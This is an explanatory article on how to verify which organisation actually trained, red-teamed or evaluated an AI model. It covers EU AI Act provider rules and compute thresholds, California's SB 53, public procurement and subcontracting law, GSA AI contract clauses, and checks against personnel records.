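# Verifying which organisation actually performs AI model development, red-teaming and safety evaluation

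## Who did the work, who controls it and who answers for it

An AI product usually carries the name of the organisation that sells it, but other organisations may have trained the model, attacked it in tests to find its weaknesses, or run the safety evaluation that the seller cites. Verifying who did this work means comparing a claim ("we trained this model ourselves", "an outside laboratory tested it") with evidence such as contracts, staff records, training logs and the model itself. People check such claims for different reasons, and an answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others. A customer may want to know whether its supplier could repair the model. A government that has paid for a national model wants to know whether it received one. A regulator needs to know which organisation to fine.

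### The work behind a model

A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The process of setting them is called training.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. It starts from random weights, and a cluster of computers works through an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the text better. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the large pre-training run is the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities; smaller experimental runs may come before it. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and they call the total "compute". For a dense language model, one in which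 every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission gives a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 50 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5×10^10) × 10^13 = 3×10^24 operations.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. One organisation can do it alone, but two often share the work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model's owner will not hand over the weights. The customer cleans, prepares and uploads its own data, the training runs on the owner's machines, and the owner charges for the run and for each use of the resulting model.

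Data labelling supplies much of the material for fine-tuning. Workers write example answers, rank one answer above another, or tag examples as correct or harmful. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. The two overlap, though red-teamers can improvise, while evaluators normally follow a procedure that others could repeat. A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims.

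Finally, hosting means running the finished model on servers so that others can use it. Customers generally reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs without giving them the weights.

### Three questions about one invented model

Suppose company A sells a model under its own name. Company B trained it, company C red-teamed it, and workers at company D labelled the data. Somebody asks whose model it is.

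People who ask who built a model may mean who performed the work. The performing organisation is the one whose staff, or the machines it runs, did a given piece of work. B performed the training, C the red-teaming and D the labelling. A performed none of these, although it may have written the specification and paid for everything. Because different organisations performed different pieces, "who built it?" has no single answer here, and a press release that names only one builder is incomplete.

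They might instead mean who controls the capability, in the sense of who can repeat, change or stop the work without another organisation's permission. The answer depends on facts not given above. If B gave A a copy of the weights with a licence to do anything with them, A can fine-tune, host or withdraw the model without asking B. A still cannot repeat the pre-training, because B has the training code, the prepared data and the engineers who know why the run went as it did. If B kept the weights and A reaches the model only through B's API, B can alter the model or switch it off, while A can do neither, even though its name is on the product. A licence that forbids fine-tuning also takes away part of A's control, even when the weights are on A's own servers. C can repeat its attacks only while somebody gives it access to the model. D can bring its labellers back, but B may be the only one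 with the instructions they followed.

Finally, they may want to know who is legally responsible for the model. In the European Union that is A, which did none of the training, red-teaming or labelling.

An organisation can do part of the work in a stage without controlling the result. In the customer-run fine-tuning described above, the customer chose and prepared the data and the owner's machines ran the training, but only the owner can run the resulting model elsewhere, copy it or delete it.

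### The provider in EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a model on its "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or brand, whether or not users pay for it. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

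A is the provider, not B, because the definition includes an actor that "has one developed". The Commission's guidelines contain almost the same example: if one actor has a model developed on its behalf by another and then places the model on the market, the first actor is the provider. A company that only hosts the online repository to which A uploads the model is not the provider either.

The provider is harder to identify when several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then markets it. The Commission expects that the coordinator will usually be the provider, but allows that the consortium itself might be, and wants each case assessed individually. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the answer depends on the facts and the contractual arrangements ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI).

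A firm that modifies another organisation's model becomes the provider of the modified model, in the Commission's view, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original training run used 3×10^24 operations, the threshold is 1×10^24, so a firm that uses 8×10^23 operations to modify the model does not become its provider.

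The rule of thumb shows why the line is relative. Further training doesn't change a dense model's P, so if all the weights are trained, comparing compute amounts to comparing the quantity of data. The original run in the example used 10 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to train on more than about 3.3 trillion to cross the line, and 8×10^23 operations correspond to about 2.7 trillion. Few firms fine-tune on anything close to that scale, and the European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its test. In the *General FAQ*, Commission officials say that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances.

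A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since developers often don't disclose it. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is one third of 10^25 operations if the original model counts as posing "systemic risk", and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Systemic risk is the Act's class for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

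| What the modifier can find out about the original | Line for becoming a provider (operations) | A modifier using 8×10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3×10^24 operations | 1×10^24 | Below the line |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | about 3.3×10^22 | Above the line |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | about 3.3×10^24 | Below the line |

The model in the running example falls in the middle row if its developer discloses nothing. The threshold is then 30 times lower, and the same modifier doing the same run is far above it. The two fixed numbers apply only where the modifier can neither know nor estimate the original figure, as the law firm Slaughter and May correctly explains. Some summaries obscure this. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the fixed numbers as though they were the general rule. The modifier can often estimate the original figure by applying the rule of thumb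 to the number of weights and tokens, if the developer has published them.

Even a known compute figure may be imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute within an error margin of 30 per cent. An original run reported at 3×10^24 operations might have taken anything from 2.1×10^24 to 3.9×10^24, which puts the true one-third threshold somewhere between 7×10^23 and 1.3×10^24. The modifier's 8×10^23 falls within that range, even before allowing for error in its own estimate. We can therefore say only that the modifier is below the threshold on the reported figures.

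A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified model falls into the same class, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for assessing and reducing risk. The original provider is not released from its duties, so Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) treats whether responsibility lies with "the original provider, the modifier or both" as an open question in practice and advises the parties to divide the risk by contract.

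All of this applies to a modifier that acts for itself. If B fine-tunes the model for A after launch, B is working on the provider's behalf, and its work is part of the lifecycle of A's model however much compute it uses. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. This is one of the few cases where legal responsibility depends directly on who has control.

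The rules differ again for AI systems, the products that firms build around models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a firm that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, becomes its provider under Article 25 of the Act, and that no compute threshold applies. The paper also finds that gaps in the definitions of "model" and "system" make it unclear who bears the provider's duties in complex products.

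These rules were still in place in late 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July of that year, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definition of a provider. The amendment also did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the July 2025 text and no later version. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, so the one-third threshold matters to any firm near it.

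### The developer in Californian law

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines developers by who trains a model rather than who sells it. A "frontier developer" is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. For instance, large frontier developers must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

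The invented model is too small for this law, at about one thirty-third of the threshold. If training had taken 2×10^26 operations, B would be a frontier developer because it trained the model, whereas in the EU it would be a contractor with no provider duties for the model. Whether A would also be a frontier developer depends on the meaning of "initiated", which the Legislature did not define. A firm that commissions and pays for a training run has arguably initiated it. But the definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power, and it is unclear whether A used any if the whole run took place on B's machines.

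If A bought a finished model from B and put its own name on it, the law would clearly not cover A, because A would have neither trained the model nor initiated its training.

SB 53 therefore comes closer than the AI Act to addressing who performed the training, but it does not address this directly. It does not cover C or D, and giving C access to a model mainly so that C can evaluate it does not count as deploying the model. The statute's definition of an affiliate uses the word "control", but there it refers to one company's control of another. A holding company may control B in that sense without employing anyone who could restart a training run.

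New York's amended RAISE Act borrows California's "trained or initiated the training" formula, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies might challenge both states' laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so the formula may not last. South Korea has instead used the idea of an "independent" model for its publicly backed national models.

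### How much a label proves

The provider of a model has not necessarily trained it, because the definition covers firms that have models developed by others. In the running example, A is the provider but did not train the model. Under the EU rules, a downstream firm can also become the provider of a model that an upstream developer supplied outside the EU and clearly and unequivocally excluded from use on the EU market. This happens if the downstream firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, even if it has never trained a model.

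The one-third test is no better a guide to who did what. A modifier that just crosses the line has done only about a quarter of the finished model's training (one part added to the original three). The modifier at 8×10^23 operations has done only slightly less, about 21 per cent, but has no provider duties. Two modifiers might even perform identical runs on the same original model and end up in different legal positions, because one received the original compute figure and the other could not obtain or estimate it.

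The European Commission lets providers leave out compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming when they measure whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, since this work only diagnoses the model. A firm could therefore spend months evaluating or red-teaming a model without changing its legal classification. Providers may also leave out the compute that trained the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. A firm could thus report its compute honestly even if much of what its model can do came from another firm's training run.

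It is also hard to check whether the report is honest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing compute-based regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported training compute is accurate, that developers have disclosed the relevant runs, or that nobody has avoided a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run across reporting boundaries. The California Legislature seems to have recognised this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a person or a model falls under them.

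A legal label is still useful, mainly because it identifies an organisation that must produce evidence. Unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption, an EU provider must keep technical documentation on how its model was developed and tested, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce such duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and to restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The first formal requests for information followed that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and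 adds that some concerned independent external evaluations.

A has to document a training process that took place in another company, so its answers can be no better than the information B gave it. A full and well-organised file proves that A holds the documents, but not that A's staff could have produced the model. If every technical page came from B, the file may even help to show that they did not.

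The developer's identity can also determine which authority supervises an AI system. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. So A might gain or lose a supervisor depending on whether it counts as the developer of the model in its product.

A's status as provider can depend on whether B developed the model on A's behalf. If it did, A is the provider. If B developed the model for itself and then supplied it to A on the EU market, the Commission regards B as the provider of the model and A as, at most, the provider of the system built on it. The weights, engineers, machines and product name could be the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know what A and B agreed, and when, to tell them apart.

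## Contracts and signed agreements

The agreement between A and B is usually the earliest written record of who was meant to do what. An investigator should ask for A's contracts with its customer and with B, the licence for the model, the agreements with C and D, and every amendment. Amendments matter because companies often divide the work differently once a project is under way.

### Which clauses to read

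The statement of work lists the supplier's tasks, and its verbs can show who is responsible for training the model. "B shall pre-train a model with 50 billion weights" assigns the training to B. B could meet the obligation in "B shall provide access to a language model" by reselling another company's model, so that wording doesn't establish who does the training. "Develop" is the vaguest of the common verbs, since people use it both for training a model and for writing an app around a rented one.

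The list of deliverables is often more informative than the list of tasks. If B must hand over the weights, training code, prepared data and training logs, A will have most of the materials it would need to repeat the training run, though not the people. A will have none of those materials if B only has to supply an API key and a manual.

The next thing to check is what rights the contract gives A. A licence lets A use something that B still owns, while an assignment transfers ownership to A. Neither necessarily puts a file on A's servers, so A could own all the rights in a model while B holds the only copy.

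A contract can give a customer ownership of changes to an AI model without a lasting right to run the model. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, would have given the government ownership of any "custom developments", including models fine-tuned for it. The contractor or its supplier would have kept the base model, and the government's licence to use the system would have ended with the contract. The contractor would then have had to delete the custom versions unless the government told it otherwise in writing.

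A subcontracting clause determines whether a contractor may pass its tasks to another firm, and whether it needs consent to do so. If the contractor may subcontract freely, its signature is weak evidence that its own staff did the training. If it needs consent, the consent letters are useful evidence because they are dated and normally name the other firm and its task. In October 2026, the US Army adopted a strict consent requirement for MAPS, a purchasing programme for professional services worth up to $50 billion. According to National Law Review's *Army's MAPS Solicitation Just Changed Again* (2026), small firms may now bid as a team if they sign an agreement that allocates the work by domain and attach it to the contract. They need a contracting officer's written approval before they add, remove or replace a partner. Someone could use the agreement and the approvals to work out which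 firm was assigned which domain on any given date.

Flow-down clauses require the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the customer, to include certain customer requirements in its subcontracts. They can leave a trail of signed documents from one company to the next, but with AI products the trail often stops at the model supplier. *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a briefing from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that prime contractors often cannot pass strict data, compliance and audit duties on to the suppliers of the large models they build on. A prime contractor may vouch for its own tool but refuse to vouch for the model inside it.

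Audit rights, which let a customer inspect a supplier's records, often stop at the prime contractor too. Loeb & Loeb advise customers to seek at least a promise that the prime contractor will try in good faith to enforce its own audit rights, or will pass on whatever reports and attestations the model's supplier makes available. Even an audit right that reaches B may not help much, because customers usually negotiate audits to check that their data is secure. An auditor with that mandate has no obvious claim to see B's training logs or the timesheets of D's labellers. C tests the model under a separate agreement, which has its own limits on what C may see and publish.

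### Selling a capability that the seller cannot keep

Suppose organisation A signs a three-year contract to supply a ministry with a chatbot. Organisation B hosts the model and licenses it to A, and either of them can end the licence on 90 days' notice. A can demonstrate the product, win the contract and run the service without saying anything false. If B gives notice at the end of month 14, A loses the model around the end of month 17, with 19 months left on the contract.

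A would still have its user interface, its customer and any fine-tuning data it had prepared. It would also have C's test report, but the report would describe a model that A no longer sells. A might connect the interface to another supplier's model within weeks, but the safety evaluation would have to start again.

While the licence lasts, a customer may not notice whether A built the model or licenses it from B, because the product has A's name on it and works the same way in both cases. The restaurant-technology firm Presto, for example, sold drive-through ordering that at first ran on another company's speech recognition. The difference is in a few clauses that customers rarely see, which set how long the licence runs, what allows B to end it, and which rights survive afterwards. Even a copy of the weights on A's own servers doesn't protect A if the licence ends with the supply agreement,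 because A may then have to delete it.

Change-of-ownership clauses commonly allow one party to end an agreement when somebody buys the other. If B has that right, a company that buys A for its AI product could lose the model by completing the purchase. Some customers protect themselves with escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the weights and code and releases it if, say, B goes bankrupt. Escrow can keep a service running, but it doesn't give A's engineers the skills to train the next version.

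The mismatch between A's two contracts would have been a serious problem under the GSA draft, which required the contractor to give the government an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract. A could safely promise this only if its own licence from B lasted at least as long and B could not withdraw it. Otherwise, the government might have lost access to the model and been left with only a legal claim against A.

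### Borrowed capacity in EU tenders

Under Article 63 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive (Directive 2014/24), a bidder that relies on another firm's finances, equipment or expertise to meet a public buyer's requirements must prove, before the contract is awarded, that it will have those resources, for example with a signed commitment from the other firm. Procurement Pathway's *Reg. 63 (PCR 2015)*, a British civil-service guide to the matching UK regulation, adds that the buyer must check whether the other firm meets the relevant criteria and whether there are grounds to exclude it. It refers readers to section 22 of the Procurement Act 2023 for the newer British provisions.

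The value of a letter of commitment depends on its wording. "B supports A's bid" commits B to almost nothing. A useful letter names the resource (such as a number of hours on a particular computing cluster, or a team of a given size), covers the whole term of the contract, and lists any conditions under which B may withdraw. If B promises access to a hosted model, the letter is decent evidence that A will have something to deliver, but also evidence that A won't control the model.

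The directive is stricter about expertise than about equipment. Better Regulation's *Article 63 Reliance on the capacities of other entities* sets out that a bidder may rely on another firm's professional qualifications or experience only if that firm will carry out the work that requires them. If A relies on B's training experience to win a contract to train a model, B has to do the training. The tender file then names the intended performing organisation before the work begins, and a later claim that "A trained it in-house" would contradict it. This rule does not apply to a borrowed cluster, so A may run the training itself on machines that it has shown a cloud company will make available.

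Article 63(2), part of the directive's *Rules on Public Contracts*, also lets buyers require the bidder to perform "certain critical tasks" directly. The power covers service and works contracts, and siting or installation work under a supply contract. A ministry that commissions a model could therefore reserve the pre-training or the safety evaluation for the bidder, but it would not have this power in an ordinary purchase of finished goods. Buyers don't have to use the power, and Procurement Pathway advises those who do to state the reserved tasks clearly in the tender documents. If the documents reserve no tasks, the winner is free to have another firm do the critical parts.

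The buyer may also require joint liability when a bidder relies on another firm's financial standing. This affects whom the buyer can sue, but a bank or parent company could be jointly liable for a model without doing any of the engineering.

### The 50 per cent limit in US small-business contracts

The US government reserves some contracts for small businesses, and it does not want them to pass most of the money to larger firms. Its main test is in section 125.6 of the Small Business Administration's regulations, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules. A small firm with a reserved services contract may not pay more than 50 per cent of what it receives to firms that are not "similarly situated", which roughly means also small and qualified for the same programme. For example, a woman-owned small business that wins a contract under the programme for such businesses can't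 count a veteran-owned subcontractor as similarly situated unless that firm is in the women's programme too.

If the prime contractor on a $10 million services contract pays $6 million to other firms, none of them similarly situated, the counted share is 60 per cent and the contractor exceeds the limit. If $1.5 million of that goes to a similarly situated firm, only $4.5 million counts, or 45 per cent, and the contractor stays within it.

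That holds only if the similarly situated firm does the work with its own employees, because any work it subcontracts counts towards the limit. If it subcontracts $600,000 of its $1.5 million, the total rises to $5.1 million, or 51 per cent, which puts the prime contractor over the limit.

Cloud costs complicate the calculation, and they can be a large part of the budget for AI work. SBA's *National Defense Authorization Acts of 2016 and 2017* (2019) introduced an exclusion for information-technology contracts that require substantial cloud computing. A contractor may leave out cloud costs to the extent that cloud computing is not the principal purpose of the contract and small businesses do not provide the service. The regulation gives no worked example for cloud costs, but its example for materials subtracts the excluded costs from both the contract value and the subcontracted amount. If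 the same method applies, excluding $1.5 million of cloud costs leaves $4.5 million subcontracted out of $8.5 million, or about 53 per cent, so the contractor still fails. It would need to exclude $2 million to reach exactly 50 per cent ($4 million out of $8 million), which the rule allows.

| How the prime contractor spends the $6m | Counted payments | Contract value used | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
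| All to firms that are not similarly situated | $6.0m | $10.0m | 60% | Fails |
| $1.5m to a similarly situated firm that uses its own staff | $4.5m | $10.0m | 45% | Passes |
| The same, but that firm subcontracts $0.6m | $5.1m | $10.0m | 51% | Fails |
| $1.5m on excluded cloud services, the rest to firms that count | $4.5m | $8.5m | 53% | Fails |
| $2.0m on excluded cloud services, the rest to firms that count | $4.0m | $8.0m | 50% | Passes |

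The regulation does not settle whether the exclusion covers buying access to a language model. A might call the fees a cloud cost because B's API runs in the cloud. But if the agency is mainly paying for the model's answers, the model looks like the principal purpose of the contract, and the fees should count.

Contracting officers may ask for proof at any time during the contract and when it ends, and the regulation names invoices, copies of subcontracts and a list of the value of tasks as evidence. According to OMB.report's *Compliance with the Limitations on Subcontracting*, they can also ask which subcontractors were not similarly situated, how much the contractor paid them and which costs it left out. Officers don't have to ask, so many contracts may end unchecked. The fine for a violation is $500,000 or the excess spending, whichever is greater. In the example, the contractor at 60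 per cent has overspent by $1 million and faces a $1 million fine, while the one at 51 per cent has overspent by $100,000 and faces the $500,000 minimum.

### When a subcontractor is the real contractor

The same agency has a second test, based on the importance of the work. Section 121.103 of its regulations, also in the eCFR, defines an "ostensible subcontractor" as one that is not similarly situated and that performs the "primary and vital requirements" of a contract, or on which the prime contractor is unusually reliant. A bidder with such a subcontractor is ineligible for the reserved contract. JD Supra's *SBA 8(a) Program Regulatory Changes* describes the ostensible-subcontractor rule as restricting who performs the essential work, and the 50 per cent limit as restricting who receives the revenue.

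In practice, meeting the first test can be enough to pass the second, even though the second appears to come close to checking who really does the job. For a services contract, the regulation treats a small prime contractor as performing the primary and vital requirements, and as not unduly reliant on larger firms, if it can show that it and any small subcontractors will together meet the limits on subcontracting. National Law Review quotes the Small Business Administration's 2023 explanation that meeting the limit is "sufficient to overcome any claim" that a contractor fails the second test.

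Passing the 50 per cent test isn't evidence that a company trained the model. Suppose A wins the $10 million contract, pays B $4.5 million to train the entire model, and keeps $5.5 million for project management, a user interface and profit. A passes the test and therefore counts as performing the primary and vital requirements, although B did all the training and A may be unable to repeat any of it. That is still a reasonable outcome for a programme that exists to direct public money to small firms.

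The way staff are counted weakens the inference further. Except in staffing contracts, workers leased from an agency count as the prime contractor's own staff, while independent contractors count as subcontractors. A could therefore pass with a team of leased engineers who all leave when the contract ends.

The rules for some joint ventures are more useful to an investigator. When a small firm and its officially approved mentor bid together, the small firm must do at least 40 per cent of the partners' combined work, and its share must be more than administrative. Where the contract is definite enough, their agreement must list the major equipment and other resources that each side brings and specify who supplies the labour. The partners must also sign reports, each year and at the end of the contract, on how they met the work requirement. An investigator would want the same documents for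 any jointly built model, but the rules require them only for this type of venture.

### GSA's clause for AI contracts

The GSA draft, published on 6 March 2026, would have created a list of the suppliers behind each AI product an agency bought. The contractor would have had to disclose every AI system it used on the contract within 30 days of the award. It would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding a new "service provider", name that provider and describe its services. The draft defined a service provider as any organisation outside the contract that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system. The list would have included B if it licensed the model to A, but not C or D, because testing a model or labelling its data is not providing, operating or licensing it.

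Contractors objected to the draft's breadth and to its ban on foreign components. GSA published a second version on 17 June, which *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026) describes as a way to gather feedback before deciding on further action. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new version replaced the single category with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own duties for the prime contractor to pass down. This version came the closest of all to recording who had developed a model, because the contractor would have had to work out which supplier was the developer.

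But a developer might have no contract with anyone in the chain. Pullin and colleagues point out that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A firm that downloads such a model doesn't negotiate a subcontract with the developer, so there is nowhere to put the clause. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes a broader objection from Nvidia's Bruce Andrews: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

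GSA largely accepted that argument. The final clause, issued on 28 September, flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI system. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the definitions of the four roles were removed. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says that the text still mentions the roles and that it is unclear whether GSA will bring back the separate clauses that went with them.

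This change makes it harder to find out who built a model. If B trains the model in advance and gives A a copy to host, B never handles government data, so the flow-down duties don't apply to it. If B hosts the same model itself, it processes the agency's prompts and the duties do apply. Whether B appears in the subcontract papers can therefore depend on whose servers run the model. The change makes more sense for the clause's stated aim of protecting data.

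The final clause still creates some useful records. Contractors must vet the subcontractors the clause covers and can use signed attestations to show compliance. They must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may have to meet the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. If a supplier withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the supplier's notice and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. These notices would give an investigator a dated history of which model was in use.

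The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to older solicitations and existing contracts, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. It is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulation that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies order. The clause covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A consultancy that uses a chatbot in its own back office is normally exempt.

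### What procurement registers make public

Contracts between private companies are usually confidential, so outsiders often have to start with public procurement registers. The EU's Tenders Electronic Daily carries notices for larger public contracts. An award notice normally names the buyer, the winner and the price, and may give the share the winner expects to subcontract. In the United States, USAspending lists federal contracts along with the first-tier subcontracts that prime contractors report.

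Registers seldom include the parts of a contract that matter most here, such as the full statement of work, the licence and the termination clause. They also list subcontractors incompletely. US reporting covers only the first tier, so if B hired D, D won't appear. It has also traditionally left out supply agreements that serve several contracts at once, which could include a company-wide licence for B's model. Finding B's name in a register is therefore good evidence that B had a paid role, but not finding it is very weak evidence that B had none. The tender documents may be more useful than the award notice, since they can show which tasks the buyer reserved for the winner.

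### From promises to performance

A contract shows who promised to do the work. The supplier may have agreed to pre-train a model and then fine-tuned somebody else's, or handed the job to another company without telling the customer. To find out what happened, an investigator has to compare the contract with the invoices and the records of what the customer accepted.

Some invoices are much better evidence than others. One that reads "milestone 3: model complete" shows only that B requested payment. A cloud company's bill for thousands of processors, charged to B's account during the months of the supposed training run, is stronger evidence that B trained the model, especially if it fits the compute estimated from the model's size and training data. However, the bill doesn't identify who operated the machines.

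Acceptance records are the customer's written confirmation that a deliverable arrived and met the specification. They are most useful when they identify the exact file, for example by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), because an investigator can then check that the accepted model is the one in the product. But customers generally accept a model because it performs well enough in tests, which a relabelled model can pass as easily as an original one. Invoices for labour are better evidence of who did the work, because they may list hours and names that an investigator can check against B's payroll.

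## Personnel records

An investigator who has names and hours from an invoice can compare them with the supplier's personnel records. Companies keep most of these records to pay people or protect systems, so a single record usually links a person to an employer or a task, but rarely both.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | The employer and job title on a given date | Which project the person worked on |
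| Payroll | Who paid the person, and for which months | Who directed the work |
| Timesheet | The hours somebody claimed for a project | Whether the person worked them |
| CV | Past jobs and skills, in the person's own words | Anything after the CV's date |
| System access log | Which account used a machine or file, and when | Who was at the keyboard |
| Security clearance | Permission to see restricted material | Whether the person ever used it |
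| Authorship list | Credited contributors and their affiliations | Each person's share, and anyone the paper omits |

The company under investigation produces most of its personnel records itself. A manager can rewrite a timesheet in an afternoon, but payroll records are harder to falsify afterwards because the tax authority and the employees' banks hold matching entries.

A company's personnel records may be honest and complete but still omit people who do the work. Scale AI supplies labelled data to AI developers. Its *Personnel, Applicant, and Candidate Privacy Policy* (2024) lists employment dates, working hours, training history and security clearances among the data it collects on its workforce. But the policy excludes freelancers on its labelling platforms, who contract with a separate company called Smart Ecosystem, Inc. A full set of Scale AI's staff records could therefore leave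 out these freelancers.

### Matching people to the work

If A's proposal names eight engineers who will pre-train a model between January and June, the investigator starts by listing their names, roles and promised hours, including any changes in later amendments.

The next step is to confirm who employs them. A's contracts and payroll show that five were on its staff throughout. One is on B's payroll, one left A in February, and one never joined.

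The five remaining engineers recorded 3,900 hours on the project, which is plausible for five people over six months. However, 3,100 of those hours went to preparing data and testing the model, and only 800 went to training.

Access logs show that the 800 hours included small experiments run by the two of the five who had accounts on the computing cluster. The main run was started on 3 March, and restarted after every crash, from a B engineer's account.

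Finally, the investigator traces each deliverable to the accounts that produced it. A's staff wrote the prepared data files, and B's engineer saved the final weights. A therefore did the data preparation and testing, and B did the pre-training. Judging by the records, apparently nobody on A's payroll has restarted a full-scale run, which matters if the ministry wants to know whether A could repeat the work.

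A check that starts from the proposal shows which of the named people were absent, but it can miss people the proposal never named. It is worth also tracing the accounts that touched the final weights to their owners and their owners' employers, which will find the people the first check missed.

Training jobs often run under a service account, which belongs to a system rather than a person, and AI agents now write and launch a good deal of code. In those cases, the investigator needs to know which organisation set up the account or ran the agent.

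### Key people in public bids

A US agency may require bidders to name "key personnel", such as the project manager or lead engineer, and to submit their CVs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) hears protests over federal contract awards, including disputes about key personnel. In *Hurricane Consulting, Inc* (2026), GAO upheld an agency's decision to reject a bid because its key personnel did not meet the minimum requirements. Bidders therefore have good reason to name their most impressive staff, even if they plan to give them little of the work.

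If a bidder learns before the award that a key person has become unavailable, GAO generally expects it to tell the agency. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the bidder can either propose a replacement and risk disqualification, or stay silent until after the award and risk a protest. A signed letter of commitment does not remove the duty, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. In one case summarised by PubKGroup, a bidder's employee resigned in February 2025, after the bidder had submitted its quotation. The bidder argued that he had left amicably and never withdrawn his letter. GAO held that his resignation was sufficient notice that he was unavailable.

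Being on the payroll does not settle whether a person is available. In *Sehlke Consulting, LLC* (2022), GAO upheld a protest against an award to KPMG because a key person had become unavailable. Crowell & Moring's *GAO Finds Key Person “Unavailable” Despite Still Being Employed* explains that the person had resigned but was still employed on the day of the award, and that the agency knew this from an existing contract. In a different case covered by PubKGroup, two of the winner's proposed people had started jobs with other employers, yet GAO did not consider them unavailable.

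The outcome can also depend on what the bidder knew. In GAO's *Regency Technologies* (2026), the protest failed because there was no evidence that the winner actually knew its proposed staff had become unavailable. An award can therefore stand even if the bid includes the CV of someone who has already left.

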